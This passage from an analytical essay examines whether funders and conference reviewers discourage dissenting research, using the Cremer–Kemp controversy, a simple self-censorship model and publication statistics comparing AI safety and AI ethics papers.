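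These promises are useful because people can hold the funders to them, but they rule out only open retaliation. The person who recommends grants said that criticism of orthodox views would count in an applicant's favour if it was "well argued". But an evaluator who rejects a conclusion may sincerely find the argument poor, as Mahoney's referees did with results they disliked.

One of the most upvoted replies, by a user called Rubi, also gave critics some reason to worry. Rubi argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them, but later clarified that this paper was no reason to withdraw anyone's funding.

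Nobody in the discussion gave an example of a donor punishing a critic. A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy thought it inconceivable that the Oxford institute would lose its grants over one paper. They also found no grants to Kemp's centre in Open Philanthropy's database, so the centre apparently had no funding from it to lose. Cremer agreed that she had not seen enough evidence to justify the senior scholars' fear, and said her own experience with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

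Little is known about Cremer and Kemp's later funding. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) lists Kemp at the same Cambridge centre in March 2023, and Cremer and Kemp published their critique as a book chapter in 2024. Neither fact shows who funded them. No public record seems to show that a donor refused either of them a grant because of the paper.

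### How an expected refusal works

A refused grant is a funder's decision, but an expected refusal exists only in the mind of the researcher. Suppose that publishing a critique is worth *b* to a researcher, that losing their funding would cost them *L*, and that they believe this will happen with probability *p*. They will publish only if

b > p × L.

The formula uses the perceived probability of losing the money, not the actual one. If the loss would be 20 times as bad as publishing is good, anyone who puts the risk above 5% will not publish, even if the funder would never retaliate.

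The same reasoning may explain why the pressure came from senior scholars. The director of an institute with 30 researchers could lose the funding for all their salaries, so *L* might be 30 times as large. If publication is worth no more to the director than to the author, the director should object whenever they think the risk is above about one in 600. Directors can therefore discourage a paper over a risk that its authors would accept.

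The belief is also hard to correct, because only those who speak out can discover that nothing happens to them. Existential-risk research is a small field, and it would take about 59 critics publishing without harm to rule out a 5% risk to each with 95% confidence. If the risk were really 5%, the chance that all 59 would escape unharmed would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

Funders can unintentionally add to this fear by not explaining their decisions. In the same discussion, Michael Plant, a wellbeing researcher, said he had tried since 2015 to interest the charity evaluator GiveWell in measures of happiness and felt that its staff were hoping he would go away. An Open Philanthropy researcher replied that he had investigated the subject in 2015 and found the evidence weak. He had published some interview notes but no report, so Plant couldn't answer his objections.

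Having more funders would help if they decided independently. In the example above, a researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance of losing their only funder would stay silent. With two independent funders, either of which would provide enough to live on, the chance of losing both is 4%, and the researcher would publish. But if the second funder usually follows the first, the chance of losing both is still close to 20%.

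None of this would show up in a funder's records. If critics drop their proposals before applying, no panel scores them, and the few who apply may succeed as often as anyone else. Researchers could report in an anonymous survey what they had decided not to write or propose, and why. At least one participant in the discussion of Cremer's post used a pseudonym because they expected open disagreement to ruin their chances of a job or grant.

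### Money and prestige for existential risk

Cremer and Kemp want existential risk studied differently, but other critics say it gets too much attention. They argue that it draws money and talent away from work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring and policing.

Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied the field's culture in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023). According to Silva and Oduro's summary in *Whose Safety?* (2026), they describe researchers who share methods and a commitment to preventing catastrophic risks, and whose funding sources overlap. They also observe that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it. People in such a community could favour familiar work without deciding to exclude anyone.

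Silva and Oduro argue that the policy frameworks AI companies publish also affect which research gets funded and published, though they give no funding data. These frameworks set out which dangers would make a developer add safeguards or hold back a model. Most have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

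Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that people on the safety side sometimes dispute that there is an imbalance, and that the two sides disagree about how much they compete for the same resources. A grant for alignment takes money from research on fairness if both are funded from a government's fixed budget for AI research, but not if the money comes from a donor who would otherwise have spent it on malaria nets.

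Bristow and colleagues trace much of the conflict to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks this is likely will want to spend more on preventing it, but may still value work on discrimination. Bristow and colleagues also reject the idea of two opposing camps, since many people hold views from both or neither, and the supposed camps support many of the same policies.

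### What *Whose Safety?* found

Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: four machine learning conferences, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts. AI safety here means work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and AI ethics means work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

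Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. In 2025 there were 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The last result depends partly on the definitions. Silva and Oduro counted social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. The studies they found showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English therefore count as ethics papers. To reduce this problem, they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their class, and found that only three described racial harm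 in the language of safety.

Those 254 papers were very unevenly distributed:

| Venues | Accepted papers | Focused on race | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and society | 1,708 | 139 | 81 |
| Language processing | 14,605 | 85 | 5.8 |
| Machine learning | 52,977 | 30 | 0.6 |

Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety does not address anti-Blackness. Their figures are good evidence that published safety research rarely discusses race, but they collected no rejected papers, so the figures can't show why.

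If machine learning conferences accept 25% of submissions, the 30 papers could have come from about 120 submissions accepted at that rate, or from about 240 accepted at half that rate.

Authors may also prefer a conference on fairness, where more readers care about the subject. A study of dialect belongs at a language conference. Others may have discussed race in the body of a paper but left it out of the abstract. Some may never have written the paper because they expected a machine learning conference to reject it.

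Only 28 of the safety papers are about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If the 30 papers on race were proof of hostile reviewers, the same reasoning would show that reviewers are also hostile to research on catastrophic risk.

Silva and Oduro plan to release their code and data, so researchers could run the same classification on ICLR's rejected papers.

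### The same complaint with different gatekeepers

Safety researchers say that conference reviewers and journal editors dismiss their work as speculative. Critics of existential-risk research say that donors, and scholars who depend on donors, discourage theirs. Both groups believe that decision-makers reject their premises and so demand more proof from them than from others. Bristow and colleagues report that both also complain of being punished professionally for raising their concerns.

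Both could be right, since most reviewers at a machine learning conference have no connection with effective altruism. A researcher who takes extinction seriously but rejects the techno-utopian approach could have trouble with reviewers, who may find the subject fanciful, and with donors, who may dislike the conclusions.

Fear of rejection probably does more damage when it concerns donors than when it concerns conference reviewers. Reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, and researchers can submit it to another conference a few months later. A donor knows who is applying and may fund their whole institute. Researchers could therefore censor themselves more for a tolerant donor than for hostile reviewers.
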